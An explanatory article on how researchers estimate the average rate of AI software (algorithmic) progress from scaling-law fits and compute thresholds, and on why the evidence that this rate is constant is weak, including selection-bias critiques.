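# Measuring AI software quality by an average rate of algorithmic progress, and the evidence that the rate is constant

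## What does it mean to measure AI software quality by one growth rate?

AI systems improve partly because developers train them with more computing power and partly because developers learn to get more out of the computing power they have. Software quality measures how much capability a given quantity of computing power yields, relative to a reference date. Forecasters would like a year-by-year record of this quality to learn whether progress is speeding up and how far it depends on buying more chips. No detailed record exists, so they use an average growth rate for a period of several years, often about threefold a year, and usually assume that quality grew at that rate throughout.

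The measure starts from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. For a language model, a common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it trains on, then multiply by six. A model with 10 billion parameters that trains on a trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP.

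Capability has no natural unit. It can be measured by a model's loss, which is its average error when predicting the next token of a text, or by its scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. New models tend to max out a benchmark within months or years, so no single test covers a long period. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale. It gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and assumes that a model's score rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability increases relative to the difficulty, passing 50% where the two are equal. The research institute Epoch AI publishes a continuously updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scale's zero point and unit are conventions, which the team set by choosing one benchmark as the reference, so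 "half a unit better" means little by itself. This is a good reason to express software progress in compute, where a threefold change means the same thing whatever the unit.

Now take models that developers built with the same methods and plot their capability against training compute, with compute on a logarithmic axis. The points lie near a rising line, the scaling curve. In an explainer for Epoch AI, the researcher Anson Ho describes better software as a shift of this line to the left: after an innovation such as cleaner training data, the same capability takes less compute. The size of the shift is the compute efficiency gain. Suppose that it is a factor of four. A developer can then reach the old capability with a quarter of the compute, or spend the old amount and get a model that would previously have taken four times as much. Hence the term effective compute:

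effective compute = A × training compute

A is software quality, set to 1 at the reference date. If the reference is 2024 and models in 2025 need a third of the compute that equally capable models needed in 2024, then A in 2025 is 3. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses the same idea when it calls one algorithm twice as good as another if it gets the same benchmark result with half the compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines A as the inverse of the training compute that a given capability requires. In its example, the training compute needed to match the loss of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so A rose 700-fold by this measure.

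Researchers often call growth in A "algorithmic progress". Ho has used the term himself but now thinks it is a misnomer, because the gains may come from better data as much as from better algorithms. "Software" covers both, as well as the methods behind reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. It does not include savings in the cost of running a finished model.

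The picture of a line sliding left assumes that the old and new lines are parallel. If a new method makes the line steeper, the gap between them is wider for large training runs than for small ones, and A has a different value at each scale. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, raises a different problem. It can greatly reduce the compute needed to reach a known level of capability. But Epoch AI's explainer points out that if no one has yet trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation does not let a developer spend 10²⁵ FLOP and get something beyond the best existing model. In that case, needing less compute for the same capability no longer implies getting more capability from the same compute, and a single A measures only the first.

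### Software quality as a residual

A developer can count the operations in a training run and test the resulting model, but can't directly measure A, the quality of the methods used to turn that compute into a model. Researchers therefore infer A by estimating how much capability should have risen from the growth in compute alone and attributing the rest of the increase to software.

Economists measure productivity growth the same way. They take the growth of a country's output, subtract the part that more labour and capital can account for, and call the remainder growth in total factor productivity, or the Solow residual, after Robert Solow. The estimate of A uses capability in place of output, and training compute in place of labour and capital.

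Suppose a developer trains one model with 10²⁴ FLOP and, a year later, a better one with an estimated 4 × 10²⁴. On the first year's scaling curve, a model as good as the new one would have taken 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Effective compute has grown twelvefold and actual compute fourfold, so A has grown threefold. If the outside estimate of the second training run was too low and the developer really used 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the growth in A drops from 3× to 1.5×, even though the models are the same.

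A correction of that size is typical of a residual, because errors in the other terms end up in it. Developers often do not disclose training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. The figure of 1.2 × 10²⁵ is also a kind of guess, since nobody ran last year's methods at that scale. Ho makes this point using GPT-4, arguing that what ten times the compute would have achieved with the techniques of the time cannot be inferred from records of the models that companies did train. Distillation also affects the residual. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the capability of its teacher, BERT, and took 3% of the compute used to train BERT. Counting only the small model's compute gives an efficiency gain of more than thirtyfold, but a developer who must first train the teacher does not get that saving.

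Benchmark scores can also overstate software progress. If developers tune their models to do well on benchmarks and the skill does not carry over to real work, scores rise faster than usefulness, and the excess counts as better software. Ho guesses that this should lower estimates of software progress only a little, since models do generalise to some extent, but he says he can't be more precise.

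None of this makes A meaningless, and economists have used the Solow residual for decades. But they can compute it every year, because national statistics include annual figures for output, labour and capital. In AI, a model is useful to the calculation only if its training compute, its release date and its score on a test that other models also took are all known, and few models meet these conditions. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) likewise notes that growth in compute is fairly easy to measure, while a clear accounting of algorithmic progress is still missing. With so few data points, researchers have mostly settled for estimating a single slope.

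### Units

Researchers report that slope as a yearly growth factor, a continuous growth rate or a halving time, which are easy to confuse. If A grows by a factor of F each year, the continuous growth rate is the natural logarithm of F. The halving time, in which the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by half, is 12 × ln 2 / ln F months. For a factor of 3, the continuous rate is about 1.1 per year and the halving time is about 7.6 months.

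| Growth in A per year | Continuous rate (ln F) | Halving time of compute needed | Compute needed after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 0.41 | 20.5 months | 67% |
| 2× | 0.69 | 12.0 months | 50% |
| 3× | 1.10 | 7.6 months | 33% |
| 6× | 1.79 | 4.6 months | 17% |
| 10× | 2.30 | 3.6 months | 10% |
| 50× | 3.91 | 2.1 months | 2% |

Growth models generally use the continuous rate, so the same progress can appear as "1.1" in one article and as "3×" in another. A reader who mistakes 1.1 for a yearly factor will think software improves by 10% a year, when the claim is that it triples.

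Rounding matters too, because the rates compound. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues report a central estimate of 8.4 months for the halving time. That is 2.69× a year, which most people round to 3×. Over ten years, 2.69× a year multiplies A by about 20,000, while 3× a year multiplies it by about 59,000.

Continuous rates are convenient because the growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its factors. If training compute grows at a continuous rate of 1.4 (about 4× a year) and software quality at 1.1, effective compute grows at 2.5, or about 12× a year. Inferring A as a residual means subtracting the growth rates of the other factors from the growth rate of the product.

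### Level, average and path

People use "software progress" to mean three different things. The level of A is its value on a given date. The average growth rate is a single number for the period between two dates. The path is the value of A at every date in that period, and a forecaster needs it to tell whether progress has been speeding up, slowing down or holding steady.

An average computed from two dates contains nothing about the path between them. In logarithms,

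average rate = (ln A at the end − ln A at the start) / number of years

and no value from the middle of the period appears on the right-hand side. Take the 700-fold rise since GPT-2. Spread evenly over seven years, it comes to about 2.5× a year. But one extraordinary year at 100× and six sluggish ones at about 1.4× would also give 700, and so would any number of other histories.

The difference can be large for a forecast. Suppose A grows 3× in each of two years in one history, and 1.5× and then 6× in another. Both histories reach 9× after two years, an average of 3× a year. A forecaster who extends the latest yearly rate predicts 27× after three years in the first history and 54× in the second. After five years, the predictions are 243× and 1,944×. A forecaster who knows only the average predicts 27× and 243× in both cases, and can't tell the two histories apart.

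| | After year 1 | After year 2 | Average per year | After year 3, at the latest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 3× | 9× | 3× | 27× |
| Accelerating growth | 1.5× | 9× | 3× | 54× |

The two histories also give different past values for A, which is 3 after the first year in one and 1.5 in the other. This matters when comparing software quality with the number of researchers working or the money spent in each year.

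Fitting a trend to many models, instead of comparing two dates, does use the points in the middle. Yet if the equation allows only one growth rate, one growth rate is what comes out, and any bend in the path turns up as scatter around the line. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues make this choice in their main model. They multiply a model's parameters and its training data by factors that grow exponentially with the calendar date, at rates that stay the same throughout the period. Constancy is thus something they put into that equation before they fit it. (They also tried versions in which other features of the equation change over time.)

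The same equation gives every developer the same software quality on the same day. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, calls this "hard to believe if taken literally", since it would rule out Anthropic having better algorithms than xAI in 2025, or xAI having better ones than academic groups. So even the level of A on a given date is a kind of average across laboratories that use different methods and keep many of them secret.

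A steady trend in capability also does not establish a steady trend in software. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that the capability of the leading models rose roughly in a straight line, by about 0.55 units a year on their scale, although their method uses no information about dates. But this trend reflects compute and software combined. If compute grew quickly in the early years and slowly later, while software did the opposite, capability could still rise in a straight line. We can infer a constant rate for A from that line only if we know that effective compute turns into capability at an unchanging rate and that training compute grew steadily.

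In a November 2025 article for Epoch AI, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill examined whether automated AI research could set off a self-reinforcing surge in software progress. To estimate how much progress a given amount of research produces, they wanted a fine-grained measure of software quality over time. They had only an average growth rate, so they assumed that progress had been constant. They thought this assumption was plausibly consistent with the existing evidence, but they called that evidence quite weak and added that progress might have accelerated with the arrival of reasoning models. They contrasted this with computer chess, where the ratings of successive programs show how playing strength changed over time.

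Better data on language models would have to come largely from the companies that build them. Ten months later, Cunningham and colleagues still put the growth rate of A inside AI laboratories among the biggest unknowns in the field. They ask first for the training compute of models released after 2024, the years for which outside estimates are least certain.

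## How is the average rate of software progress estimated?

Researchers estimate the average rate in two ways. With the threshold method, they pick a level of capability and track the least training compute needed to reach it as methods improve. With the statistical method, they collect results from many models and fit an equation that separates the effect of better software from the effects of more compute and data. The often-quoted figure of about threefold a year comes from applying the statistical method to language models from 2012 to 2023. Researchers had already tried both methods on image recognition and games.

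### The threshold method

The threshold has to be a capability that many models have reached over a long period. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) chose the accuracy of AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the wave of interest in neural networks in 2012. They trained a copy of AlexNet on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The copy's five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of the test images, and they used this figure as the threshold.

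Hernandez and Brown then took open-source versions of later network designs, trained each one from scratch and counted how many passes through the training images it needed to match AlexNet. Training compute is operations per image times images per pass times the number of passes. Images per pass is the same for every network, so it cancels out of the comparison. AlexNet needed 90 passes at 0.77 billion operations per image. EfficientNet-b0, a 2019 design, needed 4 passes at 0.39 billion. Hernandez and Brown got the EfficientNet-b0 figures from its developers and did not rerun it. EfficientNet-b0 needed about 22 times fewer passes and about half as many operations per image, so it used about 44 times less compute.

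Newer networks were not always more efficient by this measure. VGG-11 ended up more accurate than AlexNet but took 38% more compute to reach AlexNet's level. The trend therefore uses only the networks that set a new record for low compute:

| Network | Reduction in passes | Reduction in operations per pass | Reduction in training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1× | 1× | 1× |
| GoogLeNet | 11× | 0.38× (an increase) | 4.3× |
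| MobileNet v1 | 8.2× | 1.35× | 11× |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 3.8× | 5.5× | 21× |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 4.5× | 5.5× | 25× |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 22× | 2.0× | 44× |

From 2012 to 2019, this amounts to halving the compute needed every 16 months, or growth in A of about 1.7× a year. The estimate depends on how long AlexNet, the starting point, was trained. AlexNet was within a third of a percentage point of its final accuracy after 62 passes, and if its training had stopped there, the total gain would have been 30×.

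Hernandez and Brown also made rougher comparisons for other tasks, and some gave much faster rates. Seq2Seq, a 2014 translation system, took about 4.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train. Three years later, a version of the transformer, the network design behind most current language models, matched Seq2Seq about 20% of the way through a training run of 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. That is a 61-fold reduction in the compute needed, or a halving every six months. For the higher ImageNet accuracy of the network ResNet-50, the halving time was 17 months, close to the AlexNet result.

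*Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) applied the threshold method to deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns a task by trial and error. Using training curves from published papers, Dorner counted samples (steps of experience in a game or simulation) instead of arithmetic operations, because experience is expensive to collect in the real world. On 57 Atari video games, the number of samples needed halved every 10 to 18 months, depending on which earlier program set the threshold. On simulated movement tasks, it halved every 5 to 24 months when the program had access to the simulator's internal state, and every 4 to 9 months when it received only images.

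These are not growth rates of A, since a program can learn from fewer samples by using more compute on each one. They do show that extrapolating an exponential fit can give implausible results. If the trend on one simulated walking task continued, a program would learn to walk from a single sample within six and a half years, which is almost certainly impossible. Dorner also found uneven progress on the Atari games, with hardly any in 2016 and rapid gains after researchers introduced a new family of methods in 2017.

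The threshold method is easy to understand, and at its best it uses actual training runs. But the result depends on the threshold. For language models, Ho and colleagues found halving times of 14.9 months at the level of Megatron-LM, 5.9 months at the level of GPT-2 and 6.9 months at the level of Gopher. They also had few models to compare, because each comparison needs later models that perform close to the chosen level and whose training compute is known. For their main estimate, they instead used the statistical method, which can include models at any level.

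### The statistical method

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, developed this approach for ImageNet classifiers. They extended an existing dataset of 124 models and used the results in the original papers, leaving out later re-implementations. In their equation, a network's accuracy depends on its effective compute and its effective data. Each enters through an S-shaped curve, and the equation multiplies the two curves together, so a shortage of either holds accuracy down. On a logarithmic scale, with their fitted values, the compute part is:

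effective compute = constant + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(training compute)

Each year adds 0.159, while multiplying training compute by e (about 2.7) adds 0.154, so a year of better methods is worth slightly more than a 2.7-fold increase in compute. To measure the uncertainty, the two researchers refitted the equation to many datasets drawn at random from the original one, a procedure called bootstrapping. The average halving time was about nine months (2.5× a year), with a 95% interval of about 4 to 25 months. The corresponding yearly gain in effective data was too small to distinguish from zero.

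They also used the equation to estimate how much algorithms, compute and data each contributed to the improvement from one network to another. The estimates depend on the order in which one swaps the old date, compute and data for the new ones, so the final figures are averages over every order, a technique from game theory known as the Shapley value. Better algorithms accounted for 65% of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNet-50, but only 25% of the improvement from ResNeXt-101 to the later BiT-L. A lower share could mean that algorithms were improving more slowly, or that developers were adding compute and data faster.

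The term 0.159 × (year − 2012) makes progress equally fast in every year. Erdil and Besiroglu would have preferred to estimate a separate level of efficiency for each year, but they had too few models, most of them from the later years, so the yearly estimates would have been very noisy. They chose a constant rate as a compromise and warned readers not to conclude that the pace had been constant.

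### The equation for language models

Two years later, Ho and colleagues adapted the method to language models. They gathered over 400 models from around 200 papers and tested 25 themselves. They measured capability by the loss on three standard collections of text: two sets of Wikipedia articles, WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, and the Penn Treebank. They could use only the models whose loss, publication date, number of parameters and training data size they knew. This left about 231 models, whose training compute spanned eight orders of magnitude. For the main analysis, the team kept at most three models from any one paper, so that a project with many similar models would not make the results look more certain than they were.

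Their equation starts from the Chinchilla scaling law, which takes its name from a 2022 language model:

loss = E + a / N^(parameter exponent) + b / D^(data exponent)

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that remains however large both become, since no model can predict text perfectly. The term with N is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the term with D is the extra loss from limited data. The constants a and b and the two exponents come from fitting the equation to data.

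This law describes one set of methods at one time. To let methods improve, the team replaced N and D with effective parameters and effective data:

effective N = N × e^(g₁ × (Y − Y₀))

effective D = D × e^(g₂ × (Y − Y₀))

Y is the model's publication date, Y₀ is a reference year, and g₁ and g₂ are continuous yearly growth rates. Suppose two models have the same number of parameters and amount of training data, but one was published three years later and has a lower loss. The equation treats the later model as if it had e^(3g₁) times as many parameters and e^(3g₂) times as much data. The fitting procedure searches for the growth rates, exponents and constants that bring the predicted losses closest to the actual losses across all the models.

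With the published coefficients, a small yearly improvement in loss corresponds to a large gain in compute efficiency. With the amount of data held fixed, the data term shrinks by about 3.6% a year. The data exponent is only 0.040, so adding text reduces this term very slowly, and a developer using the old methods would need about 2.5 times as much text every year to get the same reduction. This gives g₂ = 0.036 / 0.040 = 0.9, so effective data double every 9.24 months. The same calculation for parameters gives g₁ = 0.004 / 0.068, or about 0.06, which is a doubling time of nearly 12 years.

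Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so the two growth rates add up to the growth rate of effective compute. In terms of doubling times:

doubling time of effective compute = 1 / (1/T₁ + 1/T₂)

T₁ is the doubling time of effective parameters, and T₂ is the doubling time of effective data. If T₁ is 141 months and T₂ is 9.24 months, effective compute doubles about every 8.7 months. This example uses rounded coefficients; the team took the median of many refits and got 8.4 months. The compute needed for a fixed capability halves in the time it takes effective compute to double.

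The split between parameters and data is too uncertain to read much into. Neither yearly improvement is statistically distinguishable from zero on its own, and refits that gave a higher rate for one tended to give a lower rate for the other. The combined rate is much better determined and is the one people quote.

Ho and colleagues tried a simpler equation that leaves out N and D and relates loss directly to total training compute and the date. It gave a halving time of one to five months, but predicted losses far less accurately than any other equation they tested. It implies that a model with a single parameter could match one with a trillion if it had 10²⁴ tokens to train on. Developers have balanced model size and data very differently over the years, and anyone using an equation that ignores this balance can mistake the effects of a poor balance for worse software.

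### Choosing among 90 versions

The main equation could take several forms. Methods might have improved the use of parameters, data, or both. Each of the three text collections might need its own constants, or even its own rate of progress. Transformers might have different scaling exponents from older designs, or the exponents might drift over time. Ho and colleagues wrote down 15 such forms and combined each with six strengths of regularisation, a penalty that discourages large coefficients, which made 90 versions.

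They compared these versions of the equation by cross-validation, which leaves one language model out, fits the equation to all the others and predicts the missing model's loss. They repeated this for every model in the dataset. A version with too many adjustable numbers will match the quirks of the models it was fitted to and predict the missing ones badly.

The team's preferred version gives each text collection its own a and b but uses the same exponents and the same rates of progress for all three. It also drops E, which the team could not estimate reliably from the data; including E changed the estimate only to 8.8 months. Another version, with a different rate of progress for each text collection, did slightly better in cross-validation, with an average squared error of 0.0485 against 0.0486. The team didn't choose it because it needed two more coefficients and did not produce a single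 overall rate, which would have made the results harder to interpret. This is reasonable given how close the errors were, but it means that the use of one rate for all of language modelling is partly a choice made for convenience.

The preferred version put the halving time at 8.4 months. The team also pooled the results of the ten best versions, which gave a similar central estimate and a wider interval. The version of the paper in the 2024 proceedings of NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, has a wide interval too, as Ho and colleagues there give 2 to 22 months around a central estimate of about 8. The intervals look more dramatic as yearly growth factors:

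| Estimate | Halving time | Growth in A per year | Interval for halving time | Interval for growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred version | 8.4 months | 2.7× | 4.5 to 14.3 months (95%) | 1.8× to 6.3× |
| Ten best versions | 7.8 months | 2.9× | 1.5 to 17.6 months (95%) | 1.6× to 256× |
| Conference paper | about 8 months | 2.8× | 2 to 22 months (90%) | 1.5× to 64× |

The upper ends of the ranges are implausible, since software quality did not grow 256-fold a year for a decade. They mostly reflect how little some versions of the equation can rule out with a couple of hundred noisy data points. The lower ends are more informative, and even there A grows by about half every year. Ho and colleagues nevertheless attributed most of the improvement in language models to scale. In their Shapley analysis, larger models and datasets accounted for 60% to 95% of the gains and better algorithms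 for 5% to 40%.

### What the fit can and cannot discover

The fitting procedure estimates a single value each for g₁ and g₂ across all years, so neither can be larger in 2020 than in 2015. The "constant exponential trend" that Ho and colleagues describe in their equation is therefore an assumption, and citing the halving time of 8.4 months as evidence that progress was constant is circular.

Cross-validation does not rescue the argument, because none of the 90 versions gave each year its own rate. The closest alternatives let the scaling exponents drift smoothly with the date. When such drift was the only kind of progress in the equation, it predicted about as badly as an equation with no progress at all. (The team separately tested for a single change of rate at a chosen year.)

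The comparison does support a positive average rate of software progress. Equations with no progress had errors of 0.063 to 0.067, against about 0.049 for the preferred version, so a model's publication date helps to predict its loss even when its size and training data are known. This would be true whether software improved smoothly or in bursts.

There is some reason to suspect that progress came in bursts. Ho and colleagues added a term for whether a model was a transformer, and estimated that this design, introduced in 2017, gave a 7.2× gain in compute efficiency (95% interval 3.3× to 45.7×). They equate this with nearly two years of average progress. Their main equation spreads the gain evenly over the whole period.

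### From a rate to a 22,000-fold gain

Ho and colleagues extended their estimated rate over 2014 to 2023 and concluded that better methods had improved performance as much as 22,000 times more compute would have. A model that took 10²² FLOP with 2014 methods would therefore take about 4.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP with 2023 methods. The figure comes from the pooled estimate of the ten best versions, and it is sensitive to the exact rate. Halving the compute needed every 8.4 months for nine years would give only about 7,400×.

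Over the same period, the compute used in training runs grew about a million-fold. Multiplying this by the gain in algorithmic efficiency gives a 22-billion-fold rise in effective compute. On a logarithmic scale, slightly under two-thirds of that growth came from physical compute.

The team called this a naive extrapolation and pointed out that they did not directly observe a gain of 22,000×, or even 10,000×, anywhere in their data. This is unsurprising, because someone in 2014 would have had to train a model with thousands of times more compute than a recent model of equal capability needs, and hardly anyone then had that much compute. Still, the estimate has not been checked directly. It also assumes that improvements are worth the same at every scale, whereas some old techniques may stop helping in large models and some new ones may do little for small models. For these reasons, Ho and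 colleagues said that their work gives no compelling evidence that developers can use modern methods to make extremely small models match much larger ones.

The estimate also stops in 2023 and leaves out post-training, the training that follows the first large run on text. Estimates for 2023 onwards tend to be higher. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that the rate was about fourfold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, lists his guess beside another recent estimate, of about threefold a year.

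## How wrong could the average itself be?

The interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months around the halving time for language models comes from bootstrapping, which can't detect a wrong equation or a bias across the whole dataset. Either error could move the average well outside the interval.

### Compute grew as the calendar advanced

The statistical method has to divide each improvement in loss between larger training runs and better software. Developers introduced both at the same time, which makes their contributions hard to separate, and Ho and colleagues list this as a limitation of their work. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an estimate that the training compute of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year.

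Imagine that every developer followed this trend exactly, so that all models released on the same day used the same compute. Suppose also that loss fell by about 7% a year. How much of the fall came from software then depends on the scaling exponent, which says how much loss falls when compute rises:

| Assumed compute exponent | Yearly fall in loss from compute | Yearly fall left for software | Implied growth in A per year |
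|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2.8% | 4.2% | 8.1× |
| 0.03 | 4.2% | 2.8% | 2.5× |
| 0.04 | 5.6% | 1.4% | 1.4× |

All three rows fit these imaginary data equally well, and adding more models on the same trend would not help to choose between them.

Developers release both small and large models in the same year, which makes it possible to estimate the effect of scale. In effect, the fitting procedure compares models of similar date, works out how much lower the loss is for the larger ones, and uses the result to subtract the contribution of scale from the yearly trend. The rest is attributed to software. An error in the exponent therefore causes an error in the estimate of A, and the table shows that even a small error matters. Ho and colleagues' data exponent of 0.040 has a 95% interval of 0.023 to 0.062.

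The method can fail altogether with fewer models. When the team left out the transformers, roughly half the data, the central estimate of the halving time barely changed, at 8.8 months. But its interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months, so it included negative halving times, which would mean that software was getting worse.

### When better laboratories choose different amounts of data

Comparing models of the same date works only if the large and small ones were built with equally good software, and Whitfill argues that they probably weren't. A laboratory decides how much compute and data to use after seeing how well its methods work, for instance in small experiments, so the quality of its software influences the size of its training run.

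To see what this does to the estimate, he simplifies Ho and colleagues' equation by treating the number of parameters as unlimited and dropping the irreducible loss. This leaves the amount of training data, D:

ln(loss) = constant − data exponent × (ln D + g × (year − reference year) + ε)

Here g is the average growth rate of effective data due to better software, and ε is how far a laboratory's software is above or below the average for its year. Researchers can look up D and the year, but not ε. If ε were unrelated to D, leaving it out would only add scatter.

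Suppose instead that laboratories with better software also use more data. Both lower their models' loss, but the fit attributes the whole reduction to data, so it overestimates the data exponent. Because data also grew over the years, the fit then attributes too much of the yearly improvement to data and too little to software. If laboratories with better software use less data, both errors reverse. Whitfill proves this for large samples, provided that data, software and the returns to data are each positive or growing, and that the negative correlation between software quality and data use is not extreme.

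He also simulated the problem, using the actual dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues' data. He set the true growth rate to 0.45 a year, about half of what they had found for effective data, and ran 1,000 simulations for each strength of correlation:

| Laboratories with better software use | Correlation of ε with ln D | Estimated data exponent | True growth of 45% a year appears as |
|---|---|---|---|
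| more data | 0.5 | too high | 16.5% |
| less data | −0.5 | too low | 93% |

These percentages are continuous rates. As yearly factors, true progress of 1.57× appears as 1.18× in one case and 2.5× in the other. The higher continuous rate is close to the 0.9 that Ho and colleagues reported for effective data, so a moderate negative correlation could have produced their result even if software was improving half as fast. Whitfill warns that the sizes of these errors depend heavily on how much he let laboratories differ, and that readers should not take them too seriously.

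It is hard to say whether dataset size and algorithm quality are positively or negatively correlated. Companies that can collect and process huge datasets tend to be good at the rest of the work too, which suggests a positive correlation. To show how it could be negative, Whitfill imagines Anthropic and xAI competing to release the best model. If Anthropic cared only about winning, and its algorithms were good enough to win with a modest dataset, it would have no reason to pay for a larger one.

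The texts used for testing are another reason to expect a negative correlation. Ho and colleagues note that many early models trained only on the training portion of the benchmark on which they were later tested. These models saw little text, but it closely resembled the test text. GPT-2 trained on far more text from the web, but without Wikipedia, and was then tested on Wikipedia articles. The choice of training text can have a large effect. In a 1.3-billion-parameter copy of GPT-3, including Wikipedia and other high-quality text cut perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) from 8.27 to 5.59 without changing the total amount of data. Where both kinds of model appear in the same year, the ones with less data seem to have better software. Ho and colleagues expect this to matter little, because most of their models trained on broader collections of text.

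### The factor of nine

As evidence for the direction of the bias, Whitfill compares two estimates of the data exponent, about 0.37 from experiments and about 0.04 from Ho and colleagues. In the experiments, one team trained many models with the same methods, so differences between laboratories could not affect the result. The software growth rate is the yearly improvement in loss divided by the data exponent, so replacing 0.04 with 0.37 makes the rate about nine times smaller.

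The factor of nine applies to the continuous growth rate, the rate in e^(rate × years), not the yearly multiple. A halving time of 8.4 months is a continuous rate of 0.99, or 2.7× a year. A ninth of that rate is 0.11, or 1.12× a year, with a halving time of more than six years. (Dividing 2.7 by nine would give 0.3×, meaning software was rapidly getting worse.) At the reduced rate, the gain from 2014 to 2023 falls from about 7,400× to 2.7×.

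A gain of 12% a year is hard to reconcile with direct comparisons such as Hernandez and Brown's, which found a 61-fold saving in compute on translation over three years and does not depend on a data exponent. That result covers only one, favourable task, but a field whose software improved by 12% a year would be unlikely to produce it.

Whitfill himself calls the factor "very much a first-pass argument", since the two exponents could differ for many reasons besides selection. His own formulas give a further reason for doubt. The calculation corrects the data exponent but leaves the yearly improvement in loss as Ho and colleagues estimated it, although the same bias would have distorted both. Correcting both at once gives:

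true g = (estimated g + h) × (estimated exponent / true exponent) − h

The new term, h, is the growth rate of training data. Whitfill doesn't report it, but his two simulated results imply about 0.95, or 2.6× a year. With an estimated g of 0.9 and exponents of 0.04 and 0.37, the true g would be about −0.75. Software would then have lost about half its efficiency in using data every year, which nobody believes, so selection can't explain the whole gap between the exponents in this simplified equation. But a true exponent of just 0.08 would be enough to reduce Ho and colleagues' estimate of software progress to zero.

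Ho and colleagues had already noticed the gap and attributed it to the scale of the models they studied. About 80% of the models with known training compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP. An older scaling law, published by OpenAI researchers in 2020, has a much smaller exponent than the Chinchilla law, but the two predict similar slopes over much of this range, so it is hard to tell them apart using data from it.

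The irreducible loss may be a better explanation. The experimental exponent of 0.37 comes from *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), which reconstructed 240 of the Chinchilla team's training runs from the positions and colours of points in a published figure. Its equation has an irreducible loss of 1.82, and the exponent describes only the loss above that. At 100 billion tokens, with unlimited parameters, this remaining loss is about 0.20 out of a total of 2.01. Doubling the data cuts the 0.20 by 22%, but total loss by only 2%. An equation without an irreducible loss, such as Ho and colleagues' preferred version, would need an exponent of about 0.03 to describe the same fall.

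If the gap comes mainly from leaving out the irreducible loss, the estimated rate of software progress could still be accurate. The rate is the ratio of the effect of a later date to the effect of more data, and the omission makes both effects look smaller in the same proportion. Selection bias, however, distorts the ratio.

Ho and colleagues gave this explanation little weight because they still got a data exponent of 0.040 when they added an irreducible loss to their equation. However, that fit put the irreducible loss at practically zero for the Wikipedia texts and about 0.1 for the Penn Treebank, so the equation was nearly the same as before. The test is therefore little evidence of what a substantial irreducible loss would do.

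The experimental exponent is also somewhat uncertain. The Chinchilla team's original fit gave 0.285, which would make Whitfill's factor seven instead of nine. Besiroglu and colleagues traced part of the difference to a fitting procedure that had stopped too early, and the Chinchilla researchers confirmed the problem. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the team's advice on balancing model size and data holds up well, but this advice depends on the ratio of the parameter exponent to the data exponent, so both exponents could be wrong by the same factor without affecting it. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of over 50 papers on scaling laws, concludes that differences in the equation, training setup, evaluation and fitting procedure can significantly change a study's conclusions. Comparing exponents across studies is therefore a weak test of selection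 bias.

In Epoch AI's February 2026 explainer, Ho called Whitfill's objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". He still thought that software was probably improving several-fold a year, partly because different estimation methods point to rapid progress. That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems if the methods share a bias, and Whitfill argues that his objection applies to almost every estimate based on models that laboratories chose to train. He suggests running experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random, or using data from cases where something unrelated to software quality changed how much compute laboratories used.

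### Easy and hard thresholds

The threshold method avoids fitting a data exponent, but its result depends on which capability researchers choose to track. In *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) explain that if the threshold is easy, early methods can reach it with somewhat more compute, so later methods save little. If it is hard, early methods might need almost unlimited compute, so nearly all of the improvement appears to come from software.

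Erdil and Besiroglu estimated the halving time for image classifiers at five levels of accuracy, now counting only a network's single best guess:

| Accuracy threshold | Halving time of compute needed | Growth in A per year |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 months | 2.9× |
| 70% | 7.46 months | 3.1× |
| 80% | 6.71 months | 3.5× |
| 84% | 5.35 months | 4.7× |
| 88% | 0.67 months | about 250,000× |

The halving time varies more than tenfold, but nearly all of the variation comes from the last row, where the accuracy was at the limit of what the best classifiers could reach. Between 60% and 84% accuracy, the halving time shortens by less than a third. AlexNet's accuracy was about 63%, near the low end of this range, and Erdil and Besiroglu give this as one reason why Hernandez and Brown found slower progress. It can't be the main reason, because even at 60% the halving time in the table is less than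 half of Hernandez and Brown's 16 months.

Ho and colleagues' three thresholds for language models gave rates within a factor of 2.5 of each other. The range was much wider when Ho, Denain and colleagues applied the method to their combined benchmark scale. They tracked the compute needed to reach a narrow band of capability, which contains few models. Their estimates ranged from 2× to 400× a year, with a central value of 10×.

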